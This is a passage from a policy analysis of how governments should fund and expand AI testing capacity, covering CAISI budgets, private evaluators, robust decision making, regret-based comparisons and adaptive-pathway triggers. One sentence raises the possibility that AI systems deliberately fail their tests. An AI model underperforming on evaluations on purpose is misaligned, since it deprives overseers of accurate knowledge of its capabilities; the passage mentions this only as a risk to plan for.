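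Public health agencies have held idle capacity on a far larger scale, and budget cuts have reduced it. In 2006 California bought mobile hospitals and ventilators to prepare for a pandemic, but it stopped paying to maintain them in 2011 when the state was short of money. The US government handed out tens of millions of masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. People remember these cases because they went wrong, so we can't infer from them how often reserves survive. They do show why reserves are easy to cut, since cutting them saves a finance ministry money at once and leaves nobody worse off until an emergency.

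An institute can protect a reserve of outside experts by giving them ordinary work, such as helping to test one current model every year. This costs more, but the government finds out whether the arrangement works, and someone will object when a budget office proposes to end it.

### The argument over budgets

In June 2026 the science committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought its $20 million a year was too little and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many specialist technical staff the centre could hire.

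| Figure for the US centre | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| House committee's bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| CNAS | $59.2 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million, plus set-up |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

IFP's estimates of $26 million for a limited centre and $84 million for an equipped one are in the same range. The proposals differ largely because they give the centre different jobs. The federation's figure, for example, would cover 80 to 150 technical staff who would also carry out safety research and brief the president in emergencies. CNAS notes that its proposed budget would be less than half a per cent of private investment in AI in 2024. This comparison makes the sum look affordable but does little to show whether it is the right amount.

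Obernolte's uncertainty is a good reason to begin with less than $100 million, but it doesn't justify writing a low ceiling into law. In the United States, an authorisation normally sets the most that Congress is expected to provide, and separate spending bills provide the money. Congress could authorise $100 million, appropriate $30 million in the first year and raise the amount later without reopening the law. A $20 million ceiling that lasts until 2032, together with a cap on experts, would be like building the garage with weak columns, because expansion would probably need a new law. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

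### Is there a case for almost unlimited spending?

Winter and Bullock consider budgets of this size far too small. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to regulate AI lightly for now while governments prepare to regulate it well. It rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that this will happen within ten years.
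- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

From these they conclude that preparation deserves "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They think the only downside worth worrying about is harm to innovation. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its money and a 5% chance of doing some good would still be justified a thousand times over.

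For that last claim to hold, a success must be worth 20,000 times what the measure costs, because a 5% chance of success has to repay the cost a thousand times on average. A $100 million measure would have to produce $2 trillion of benefit. Preventing a catastrophe could be worth that much, but many results that count as "some positive impact" would not be. In the running example, where success is worth three times the cost of the full build, a 5% chance of a near arrival makes the full build a loss of 85 units and the first stage a loss of 10, while waiting gains 5.

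A measure that passes this test may still not be the best use of the money, because the same 5% argument would also support vaccines, secure data centres and many other projects. A government that can't fund or staff them all has to compare how much good each would do with the next dollar.

That question matters because each additional dollar spent on tests tends to achieve less than the one before. An illustration with invented numbers, based on the detection formula of Bova and colleagues, shows how much less. Suppose perfect testing would prevent an average loss of D million dollars a year, and a yearly budget of B million dollars leaves a fraction exp(−B/50) of that loss unprevented. The first $50 million prevents 63% of the loss, the second 23% and the third about 9%. The government should stop when another dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, which happens at

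B = 50 × ln(D/50).

The best budget is about $150 million a year if D is $1 billion, $380 million if D is $100 billion, and $610 million if D is $10 trillion. It grows only about fourfold when D grows ten thousandfold. Winter and Bullock would fund much more than tests, including better security at AI companies and protection for whistleblowers, and each of these has its own best budget. The total could therefore be well above any figure in the table, though still far from unlimited.

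The same formula strongly supports their position on present spending. If D is $1 billion and the budget is $10 million, another dollar would prevent about $16 of loss.

Governments are likely to run short of staff before they run short of money. Winter and Bullock call recruitment the most important part of building capacity and say that larger budgets are necessary but not sufficient. According to CNAS, the best-paid post in the part of the 2025 budget request that covered AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. Raising the pay of 150 people from $164,000 to $370,000 would cost about $31 million a year. A rich country has the money for this, but its pay rules would have to allow such salaries.

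A government can't outbid AI companies for every researcher it wants. Bullock (2026) mentions that Meta has offered ten-figure packages to leading AI researchers. One such package would use up at least a century of CAISI's current budget. A government could also end up hiring from METR, Apollo Research and the few other independent evaluators. The public would then pay more for testing and get little more of it, at least until new people had been trained.

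Winter and Bullock call for restraint in regulation because they want to avoid rules that prove hard to reverse. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. But a government that holds back also leaves developers free to make irreversible choices, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights. Winter and Bullock allow that firm regulation may become necessary once serious risks appear. For open-weight models, a government that wants to keep its options open would need to have the legal power to delay releases in place before the first dangerous one, even if it never used that power.

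### Leaving the tests to private evaluators

A government could also keep its own investment small and let private organisations do most of the testing. Dean Ball, a former White House official, has proposed private governance for advanced AI, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets". As Bullock describes these schemes, the government would certify private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI companies that chose to take part. Several US state bills would set up similar bodies, called independent verification organisations.

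Private bodies can pay market salaries, change their methods quickly and adopt AI tools without waiting for a procurement office. These are serious advantages when evaluators are so scarce. Winter and Bullock support the idea and want governments to subsidise independent evaluators, but they think public capacity is still needed. Both schemes rely on a capable government office to judge which private regulators are competent and revoke the licences of those that aren't.

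This reply shows that the government needs some capacity, but not that it needs much. An office that licenses evaluators and repeats a sample of their tests might need far fewer staff than a full institute. The case for a larger office has to rest on work that private evaluators can't do.

Some testing needs government involvement, such as weapons tests that rely on secret data. According to CNAS, Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear security agency since early 2024 to assess its models for nuclear risks. Private evaluators also depend on developers for access, and developers have reasons to withhold it. Publishing worrying results can make a company's model look more dangerous than a competitor's model that behaves the same way. CNAS reports that lawyers advised one leading developer not to work with the government on weapons-related assessments, because the results might expose it to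 liability or regulation. A public institute would face this problem too, unless it had legal powers or could offer developers some legal protection in return.

Companies can also fall short of voluntary commitments under commercial pressure. Google promised in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing a short description of the model and more than a month before publishing a fuller safety evaluation. And if one company refuses to follow an industry standard, the others can't force it to.

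In the first stage, the government should probably pay private evaluators to run tests that need no secrets and reserve its scarce staff for classified work, hosting model weights and checking the private results. It could then expand partly by enlarging contracts, which is faster than hiring.

### Would more capacity lead to overregulation?

Some libertarians object to building any capacity in advance because they think regulators who have it will start to see reasons to use it. In their view, an institute with 200 evaluators and a large budget has an interest in finding dangers that justify both.

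Winter and Bullock concede that they can't rule this out. They reply that most of their proposals, such as gathering information, running tests and hiring experts, don't let officials restrict anyone, and that elected politicians should supervise any powers that do. Bullock adds that companies may come to prefer a competent regulator. If public alarm about AI rises suddenly, politicians will regulate anyway, and officials who understand the technology are more likely to address the actual problem.

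The reply works well for testing, since a test can show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities as well as that it has them. It works less well for compulsory reporting, which Winter and Bullock admit could become burdensome. They also warn that regulatory regimes are hard to change once governments have committed to them, which slightly weakens their case because the same is often true of agencies. It would help to set a date on which the institute's budget falls unless legislators renew it, though this would also expose the institute to the kind of cuts that emptied the pandemic stores.

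CNAS offers nuclear power as evidence that preparation prevents overreaction. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after it and the Chernobyl disaster. CNAS fears that one serious AI incident could cause a similar backlash if the public sees no credible safeguards. However, the United States already had a specialised nuclear regulator in 1979, which weakens the comparison. The regulator's expertise did not prevent the backlash, and some critics of nuclear policy blame the regulator for part of it.

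### Would it concentrate power?

A more serious worry is that a government might use its new capacity against its opponents or to entrench itself. Winter and Bullock largely accept this worry, so they leave wider emergency powers out of their programme. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But they argue that being good at safety tests adds little to a government's ability to threaten its own citizens.

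That is probably true of the tests themselves, but not of control over the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former government officials who said the White House had recently asked officials at CAISI, now called CAISSI, to report informally to one of its own offices. It also reports that the centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and that it has stopped publishing its evaluations. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

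No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a result. But a government that controls unpublished results could use them selectively, delaying one company's model and letting another's proceed. Winter and Bullock's main safeguard is oversight by Congress and the White House. White House oversight is no protection when the pressure comes from the White House, and Congress has been slow. Its members began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing. Just after the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has handled much of American technology regulation, a reader who replied to Bullock's article doubted that an agency under such direct presidential control could build up expert staff.

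Keeping the institute small would not solve this. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has still come under political pressure. Disclosure rules would help more, such as a legal duty to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time and give the full version to legislators of both parties. A government can adopt such rules cheaply in the first stage, before the institute has findings that anyone would want to hide.

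## Which spending plan holds up when nobody agrees on the odds?

In the running example, the first stage is the best plan for anyone who puts the chance of a near arrival between 20% and 80%. That doesn't resolve a disagreement between a minister who says 10% and another who says 90%. The example also treats the build time and the quality of the tests as known, though people dispute those too. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for problems like this, called robust decision making. Analysts who use it work out where each plan fails before they debate the odds.

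### How the method works

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. The first is to structure the decision by listing the uncertain factors outside the decision-maker's control, the options, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them, usually expressed as a computer model.

In the second step, analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors. They choose the combinations to cover the plausible range, so how often a future appears in the runs doesn't indicate how likely it is.

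The third step, scenario discovery, is a statistical search for what the failures have in common. A widely used algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the edge of one factor's range, each time choosing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. The result is a short description such as "the plan fails when rainfall drops sharply and imports shrink". Analysts judge the description by its coverage (the share of all failures that fit it) and its density (the share of runs fitting it that are failures).

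In the fourth step, the decision-makers look at the trade-offs. They may accept a plan's weakness because avoiding it would cost too much, or they may change the plan and repeat the steps.

### A water agency in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency served about 800,000 people east of Los Angeles and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. Its 2005 plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and increasing recycled water use more than sixfold. The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but it had not checked how the plan would perform if the climate changed.

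RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested it. They built a simulation of the region's water flows, combined it with projections from 21 climate models, and ran the plan through 200 scenarios that differed in climate, groundwater behaviour, urban growth, prices and how well the agency met its own targets. For each scenario, they added up the costs of supplying water and of any shortages over 35 years. They counted the plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the agency expected to pay.

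The existing plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 scenarios. Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change strongly affected imported water, and less rain seeped into the groundwater basin. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, found that these conditions accounted for 70% of the failures.

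The researchers then compared nine plans. Four added measures only at the start. Another four could also add water-saving and storm-water projects later if the agency's spare supply fell below a set level. Just letting the existing plan update in this way cut failures from about 120 to 30. Doing everything at once removed almost all of them, but RAND warned that this might take more staff time and political goodwill than the agency had, which the model did not include. The agency decided to invest more in efficiency immediately and monitor the rest.

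This is good evidence that a plan designed to change can do much better than a fixed one, but weaker evidence about how much to spend early. Many of the agency's local projects were cheaper than imported water, so acting early would save money even if the climate stayed the same, whereas a government that builds a test centre would save nothing if the danger never came. The researchers also left out every scenario in which rainfall rose, which made the case for extra measures look stronger than it would have with those scenarios included.

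### The regret of each plan

In many studies, analysts compare plans by their regret, which is the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. If u(i, j) is the value of plan i in future j, its regret is

max over all plans k of u(k, j) − u(i, j).

The running example has two futures. Under the table's assumptions, a government that waits a year loses 30% of the benefit, and the first stage preserves all of it.

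| Plan | Value if the capability is near | Value if it is far off | Regret if near | Regret if far off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First stage | 180 | −20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Full build | 200 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first stage is never the best plan in hindsight, but it is always within 20 units of the best. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should choose it, and can do so without knowing the odds.

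If p is the chance that the capability is near, the table gives an expected regret of 100p for waiting, 100(1 − p) for the full build, and 20 for the first stage whatever p is. The minister who puts p at 10% would prefer to wait, and the minister who puts it at 90% would prefer the full build, each with an expected regret of 10. Agreeing on the first stage adds 10 to each minister's expected regret, by their own odds. If the first minister accepted the full build instead, the expected regret by that minister's odds would rise from 10 to 90.

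### Testing capacity in 24 futures

Two futures are too few to show where a plan breaks. A proper study would vary at least six factors.

| Uncertain factor | Range worth exploring |
|---|---|
| Arrival date | Already here for cyber attack; for other capabilities, 2027 to never |
| Warning time | None to several years |
| Build time | A few months with borrowed facilities to three years or more |
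| Test quality | Suites that miss most dangerous models to suites that miss few |
| Access | The model's full parameters, ordinary use before release, or nothing until release |
| Political support | A steady budget and officials who act on warnings, to cuts and ignored results |

A government would compare waiting, several versions of the first stage, and the full build. It might measure each plan by the harm prevented, the money lost if the danger never comes, and the number of months in which the government can't test a dangerous model. Some of the relationships needed for this comparison already exist. For example, the detection formula of Bova and colleagues links the quality of a test suite to the chance of missing a danger. Experienced officials would have to supply others, such as how a budget cut affects access to models.

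A much smaller version with invented numbers shows the steps. The capability arrives in one, two or three years, or not at all. A full build takes 12, 18 or 24 months. If the capability arrives, good tests are worth 300 units and poor tests 150. Together these give 24 futures. As before, the benefit is spread evenly over the three years after arrival, the government learns the truth after a year, and the first stage halves the remaining build time. Costs and the discount rate are unchanged, and a government that has waited or built a first stage builds nothing more if the cost would exceed the benefit.

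If a regret of up to 30 units is acceptable, the full build fails in the six futures where the capability never arrives, and waiting fails in seven futures. Waiting fails in every future where the tests are good and the centre opens after the capability has arrived, so this description has a density of 100%. It covers five of the seven failures.

Starting with a first stage fails in only two futures. In both, the capability arrives within a year, the tests are good and a full build takes no more than 18 months. A government that built everything at once would be ready on time or six months late, while one that began with a first stage would still be finishing the centre.

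The government could deal with that weakness by revising its plan to pay private evaluators to run tests until the centre opens, with its own first-stage staff supervising them. If it had waited, it would have nobody to judge their work. If these contracts replaced all the benefit lost by opening late, the revised plan would be acceptable in all 24 futures as long as the contracts cost no more than 10 units. That assumption is generous, because private evaluators can't run tests that depend on secret data. The next round of analysis should therefore vary how much of the lost benefit they can replace.

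The example leaves out access, political support and false warnings. A fuller model would probably show more ways the first stage could fail, such as a finance ministry refusing to pay for the second stage.

### Different rules choose different plans

The results above depend on counting a regret of 30 units as acceptable. The next table applies seven rules to the same 24 futures.

| Rule | Wait | First stage | Full build | Best plan |
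|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | 109 | 65 | 100 | First stage |
| Smallest average regret | 30 | 18 | 25 | First stage |
| Best result in the worst future | 0 | −20 | −100 | Wait |
| Best result in the best future | 182 | 180 | 200 | Full build |
| Most futures with a regret of 30 or less | 17 | 22 | 18 | First stage |
| Most futures with a regret of 15 or less | 11 | 8 | 18 | Full build |
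| Most futures without a net loss | 24 | 17 | 18 | Wait |

The first-stage plan ranks first in three of the seven comparisons. When the acceptable regret is lowered from 30 units to 15, it falls from first to last, because it nearly always does slightly worse than the best plan. An official could make any of the three plans rank first by choosing which rule to apply.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains why such rules disagree. Each rule combines three choices. The analyst first decides whether to measure a plan's result directly, as regret, or as a pass or fail. The analyst then chooses which futures to count, and the more a rule concentrates on the extreme ones, the more cautious it is. Finally, the analyst combines the remaining numbers, for instance as an average or as a measure of spread. The paper checks this account on water supply in Adelaide, the management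 of Lake Como and flood protection on a river modelled on the Rhine.

The worst-case rule is a poor guide to investing in testing capacity. If the list includes even one future in which the danger never comes, the rule favours waiting, however likely or harmful the danger is in the other futures. This happens because the example measures the benefits of testing and gives a government that does nothing a score of zero. If the analyst recorded the harm itself, the worst future would be one with a dangerous capability and no tests, and the same rule could favour building. Regret does not have this problem because it depends only on the differences between plans within each future, and adding the same amount to every plan's result leaves those differences unchanged.

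Ranking plans by maximum regret also has a flaw, because the order can depend on plans nobody would choose. In the two-future example, we could add a crash programme worth 300 units if the capability is near and −300 if it is far off. If the capability is near, the regret of the first stage then rises from 20 to 120, and that of the full build from 0 to 100. The full build now has the smallest maximum regret and the crash programme the largest, although nobody has learned anything new about the first two plans or the danger.

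In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, climate economists Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) used regret to compare climate policies. They built 100 different models of the climate and the economy, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised average welfare, with all the models weighted equally, did so nearly 30 years later.

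The main reason was that emitting too much was a worse mistake than emitting too little. Among policies that missed the ideal total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, those that emitted too much had about four times the average regret and about 15 times the largest regret of those that emitted too little. Testing capacity has the same pattern if the harm from opening late is much greater than the cost of opening early. In the two-future table, both regrets are 100 because its 30% loss from waiting is the break-even point found earlier.

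Rennels and colleagues also minimised average regret, and the resulting policy again reached zero in 2050. This is puzzling because, if regret and welfare are in the same units and the futures have equal weights, the policy with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest average welfare. The 30-year gap may therefore come partly from how they converted welfare into regret, or from which policies they compared, as well as from caution.

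*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five rules on a European energy problem and recommends using several at once. That is sensible for testing capacity too, because a government would at least find out whether its preferred plan wins under most rules or only under the one its advisers picked.

### Which futures belong on the list?

The 24-future example groups all the futures without a dangerous capability under a single arrival date, "never". An analyst might reasonably split that date into arrival in 2045, arrival in 2065 and no arrival. If testing capacity built now is worthless in all three cases, the split changes nothing of substance. But it raises the number of futures to 36, which is enough for waiting to overtake the full build. At a tolerance of 15 units, waiting is now acceptable in 23 futures, the full build in 18 and the first stage in 8.

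Copies of a future don't affect the smallest-maximum-regret rule, because they don't change the largest regret. But the rule is very sensitive to extreme futures. Suppose the two-future example gains a third future in which good tests would prevent ten times as much harm, worth 3,000 units, and the first stage would preserve only 90% of that. The largest regret becomes about 1,080 for waiting and 540 for the first stage but stays at 100 for the full build, so adding this one future changes the recommendation to the full build.

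People in the AI debate could easily add such rows. Some think an AI catastrophe could kill most of humanity, and if an analyst gives that future a large enough loss, it will outweigh everything else on the list. If the analyst leaves it out, the other futures determine the result. Either way, the analyst is judging whether the future is plausible enough to count, which is hard to separate from judging how probable it is.

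A study could reduce this problem by fixing the list of futures before anyone sees the results, and by letting each side add the futures it cares about. It should then report the recommendation with and without the most extreme futures.

### Do the odds come back unstated?

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise this problem in general terms. They ask whether robust decision making sounds convincing only because its users quietly rely on the probabilities they claim to do without. They also ask why a government should look for a plan that is good enough across many futures rather than look for the best plan and count robustness as one of its merits.

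The running example suggests why their first question matters. A classic rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz scores each plan by giving its best result a weight of a, which represents optimism, and its worst result a weight of 1 − a. In the two-future table, every plan does best if the capability is near and worst if it is far off. The scores are therefore 100a for waiting, 200a − 20 for the first stage and 300a − 100 for the full build. These are the formulas for expected value, with a in place of the probability p. A minister who sets a at 0.5 will therefore choose as if the odds were even.

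Counting acceptable futures similarly relies on weights. If every future counts once, the 24-future example gives a quarter of the weight to futures in which the danger never arrives. Splitting each of those futures into three raises their share to half. The smallest-maximum-regret rule uses no fixed weights, but someone must still decide which futures are possible.

People who are shown no probabilities may still infer their own. Lempert reports that after RAND's final workshop with the California agency, 40% of participants thought bad outcomes from climate change were more likely than they had believed before. They may have learned this from the climate projections, but some may have mistaken 120 failures in 200 scenarios for a 60% chance of failure.

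Info-gap theory, a related method developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is more sharply disputed. The analyst starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a plan stops meeting its goal. The plan that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

Suppose a government wants to open a test centre before a capability arrives. If it waits a year and then builds for two, the centre will open in three years. If the government's best estimate is that the capability is 20 years away, the plan tolerates an error of 17 years and looks very safe. If the best estimate is four years, the plan tolerates an error of only one. Forecasts differ by about this much, so under this method, how safe the plan looks depends on which forecast the analyst starts with.

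Sniedovich (2010) makes a similar complaint in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, which proves that the method's robustness measure is a simple case of the old worst-case rule, applied to a region around the estimate. When the uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, and a search that starts at the estimate and stops at the first failure gives little information about the rest of the range. Defending the method on the grounds that distant values are less plausible brings back the likelihoods it was meant to avoid, and Keith Hayes and colleagues, quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, object that users bring in plausibility "in an ad hoc manner".

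In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend the approach. They argue that trying to maximise expected value may be self-deception when nobody can give honest probabilities. They recommend deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

Invented odds can give false confidence. A cabinet paper that puts the chance of a dangerous biological capability by 2029 at 34% would probably get more trust than it deserved. But choosing the plan that works in "the widest set of circumstances" requires a way to measure width, and the example with 36 futures shows that the choice of plan can depend on which measure is used.

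Robust decision making is less exposed to the criticism than info-gap theory, because it searches the whole range instead of starting from one estimate. It also doesn't require its users to finish with a rule. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) presents it as a way to reach better decisions without better predictions. In practice, analysts often end by showing how likely a troublesome future would have to be before another plan became preferable. This brings probabilities back explicitly, once the participants can see which ones matter. Each plan is preferable over some range of probabilities, so the two ministers would need to discuss only which range the chance of a near arrival falls in, which is easier than arguing about an exact date.

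However, the method doesn't always give an answer. If the ministers still disagree after seeing the analysis, they will have to bargain or vote. The method can also be hard to follow. The California participants strongly agreed that the results of scenario discovery were usable in planning, but strongly disagreed that the results were easy to explain to decision-makers.

### What AI policy has borrowed so far

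People who work on AI policy use the vocabulary of robustness, but apparently none of the calculations. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes the most direct case for robust decision making. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies work well for deciding whether to release a model but poorly for preparing for what happens if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for a shared set of scenarios. An official body would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and companies might lose a bond if they didn't act as promised.

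Mengesha does not test any plan against a set of possible futures. The register could still show what officials and companies would do with a worrying test result. An analyst modelling testing capacity badly needs this information and would currently have to guess.

For *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), evaluators judged more than 40 policies against five scenarios: a plateau, dominance by a few companies, a US–Chinese arms race, international cooperation, and a takeoff in which AI automates its own development. They kept 20 that seemed to do well in all five. These include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, which CFG considers very urgent, and building a high-security data centre, which it would start now because construction takes years.

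The scores come from expert judgement, with extra weight for policies that evaluators were confident about and placed in their personal top ten. Expert judgement can draw on knowledge that no model contains, but it can't show how much worse a policy does in futures that are bad for it, or what fixing the policy would cost. Five scenarios may also miss the combination of conditions that makes a policy fail. In the 24-future example, the first stage failed only when three conditions held at once, and evaluators working from five broad scenarios could easily have overlooked that combination.

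CFG also warns governments against picking single items from its list, saying that partial implementation would not bring partial results. If so, the package has a weakness that the scenarios don't test, because it depends on many national parliaments and the European institutions passing 20 measures. A plan for testing capacity would be more robust if its first parts were useful even if the later ones were never funded.

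Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, use the word "regret" loosely in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. One of their five criteria is that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Another is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody could misuse. They include the institute's earlier call to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and say CAISI's independence and direct line to senior officials matter more than its size.

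Fist and colleagues' criteria mostly concern regret in the future where the danger is far off. They don't calculate that regret or compare $84 million with a smaller or larger budget in the future where the danger is near. On the two-future table, waiting would pass the same test, because it has no regret if the danger never comes. They argue separately that being unprepared would have serious consequences, but their list doesn't show which of the 23 measures would prevent the most harm for the money.

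Xavier proposes a framework for public bodies, meant to stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. It combines regular monitoring with controls that tighten when certain capabilities or incidents appear. The framework synthesizes other people's work, and Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested it.

A 2026 proposal for a consultancy that would run thousands of simulated futures for AI think tanks started from the observation that nobody seemed to be doing this in AI governance. The effort of building a first model is no longer much of a reason to hold off. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain-language descriptions of two planning problems into lists of uncertainties, options and goals, and then into Python code that runs in a standard package for exploring many futures. They got acceptable results after a few rounds of human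 correction.

The lake pollution problem is a textbook case with published code that the AI may have seen in training. The other problem, about a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market, has no single standard version, so it is a slightly better test. Both are better understood than AI testing. An AI could write a model of a test centre in an afternoon, but the hard part would be getting forecasters, evaluators, companies and finance officials to accept the relationships in it.

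Governments should also avoid relying on one shared model to compare spending plans. If several governments used the same model and it left out, say, the possibility that AI systems deliberately fail their tests, none of them would be prepared for it. A few competing models would cost little more, and a plan that did well in all of them would deserve more confidence than one that came out best in a single model.

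## Which signals should trigger expansion, and do they come early enough?

A government that starts with a small test centre needs to know when to expand it. The Californian water agency's plan failed far less often once it included a rule for adding projects whenever spare supply fell below a set level. Adaptive pathways planning builds a whole strategy from such rules. Whether the method suits AI depends on how much warning the rules would give.

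### How adaptive pathways work

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for planning under deep uncertainty. Planners list their possible actions and identify the conditions under which each would stop meeting their objectives. These conditions are the action's adaptation tipping point. If a dike can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise, its tipping point is half a metre, whether the sea gets there in 2060 or 2110, so people can agree on the tipping point even if they disagree about when the sea will reach it.

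The planners then work out which actions could take over at each tipping point. They often draw these options like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations mark where planners can switch to another line. Some switches are cheap, but others become impossible if, for example, developers have built houses on the land a new barrier would need.

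Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, describe the finished strategy as a set of initial actions, long-term options, and signals for when to take up an option or rethink the plan. Planners watch indicators, called signposts, and start a prepared action when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next action takes time to carry out.

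### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known example is the plan England's Environment Agency published in 2012 for adapting London's tidal flood defences up to the end of the century and beyond. These defences include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against high tides, and walls and embankments along the river. According to *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property.

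Until 2035 the agency will maintain the existing defences, reserve land for future ones and monitor the estuary. From then until 2050 it will raise walls and embankments, and in about 2040 it will choose a long-term option for the barrier (*Thames Estuary Asset Management TEAM 2100 programme*). The signposts are ten indicators, ranging from sea level and river flows to the people and property in the flood plain (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021).

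*APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) lists the limits. One is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. The others apply to the water level that a flood has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year, which must not exceed 6.5 metres above the national reference height at the barrier, or 5.24 metres above it at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. Builders have to finish the next improvement before the estuary reaches the relevant limit, so planners project that date and count backwards from it.

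Closures are limited because, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, which makes the barrier less reliable. They also harm water quality upstream and obstruct ships. If the agency raises the walls upstream, it can let higher tides through and close the barrier less often. Closures are a good signpost because the operators can count them every year, long before a flood shows that the defences are inadequate.

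The Environment Agency has since completed its first full review. The table combines information from its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

| | 2012 plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to plan higher defences downstream of the barrier | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Deadline for those defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Deadline for higher defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
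| Deadline for choosing the barrier's long-term option | 2050 | 2040 |
| Date by which that option must work | 2070 | 2070 |

The sea had risen about as fast as the original plan assumed, so the 2070 date stayed. The upstream deadline moved because rising water was making the barrier close more often. The other two changes came from longer estimates of planning and approval time. The agency now allows 30 years, up from 20, between choosing the barrier option and having it in operation. Planning for the downstream defences has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035, even without allowing for construction.

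The review also showed the value of not choosing early. In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. It now finds that all seven options are much closer in costs and benefits, and will keep them all open until it decides. But the plan has not yet reached its first major deadline, so it is better evidence that a government can keep such a plan up to date than that the government will pay when a trigger arrives.

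### The warning-time rule

Waiting for a signal works only if

warning time > decision time + build time.

Warning time starts when officials can recognise the signal and ends when the dangerous capability arrives. Decision time covers the steps between recognising the signal and starting work, such as ministerial approval and a budget vote. If a full test centre takes 18 months to build and the decision takes six months, the government needs two years of warning.

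When an indicator grows at a steady rate, officials can calculate where to put the trigger. Suppose it doubles every d months and the danger lies at level L. The trigger should be no higher than

L × 2^(−(decision time + build time)/d).

For example, officials might believe that a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours (an invented figure). In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the length would double three times in two years, so officials would set the trigger at an eighth of 40 hours, or five hours.

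Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months by February 2026. At that rate, models would go from five hours to 40 in 14 months, and the centre would open ten months late. For it to open on time, the trigger would have had to be about 70 minutes. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too.

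### A pathway for testing capacity

No government appears to have published a pathway of this kind for AI testing. The one below is illustrative, and a real one would need separate triggers for each capability.

| Step to start | Signpost | Trigger | Build time to subtract |
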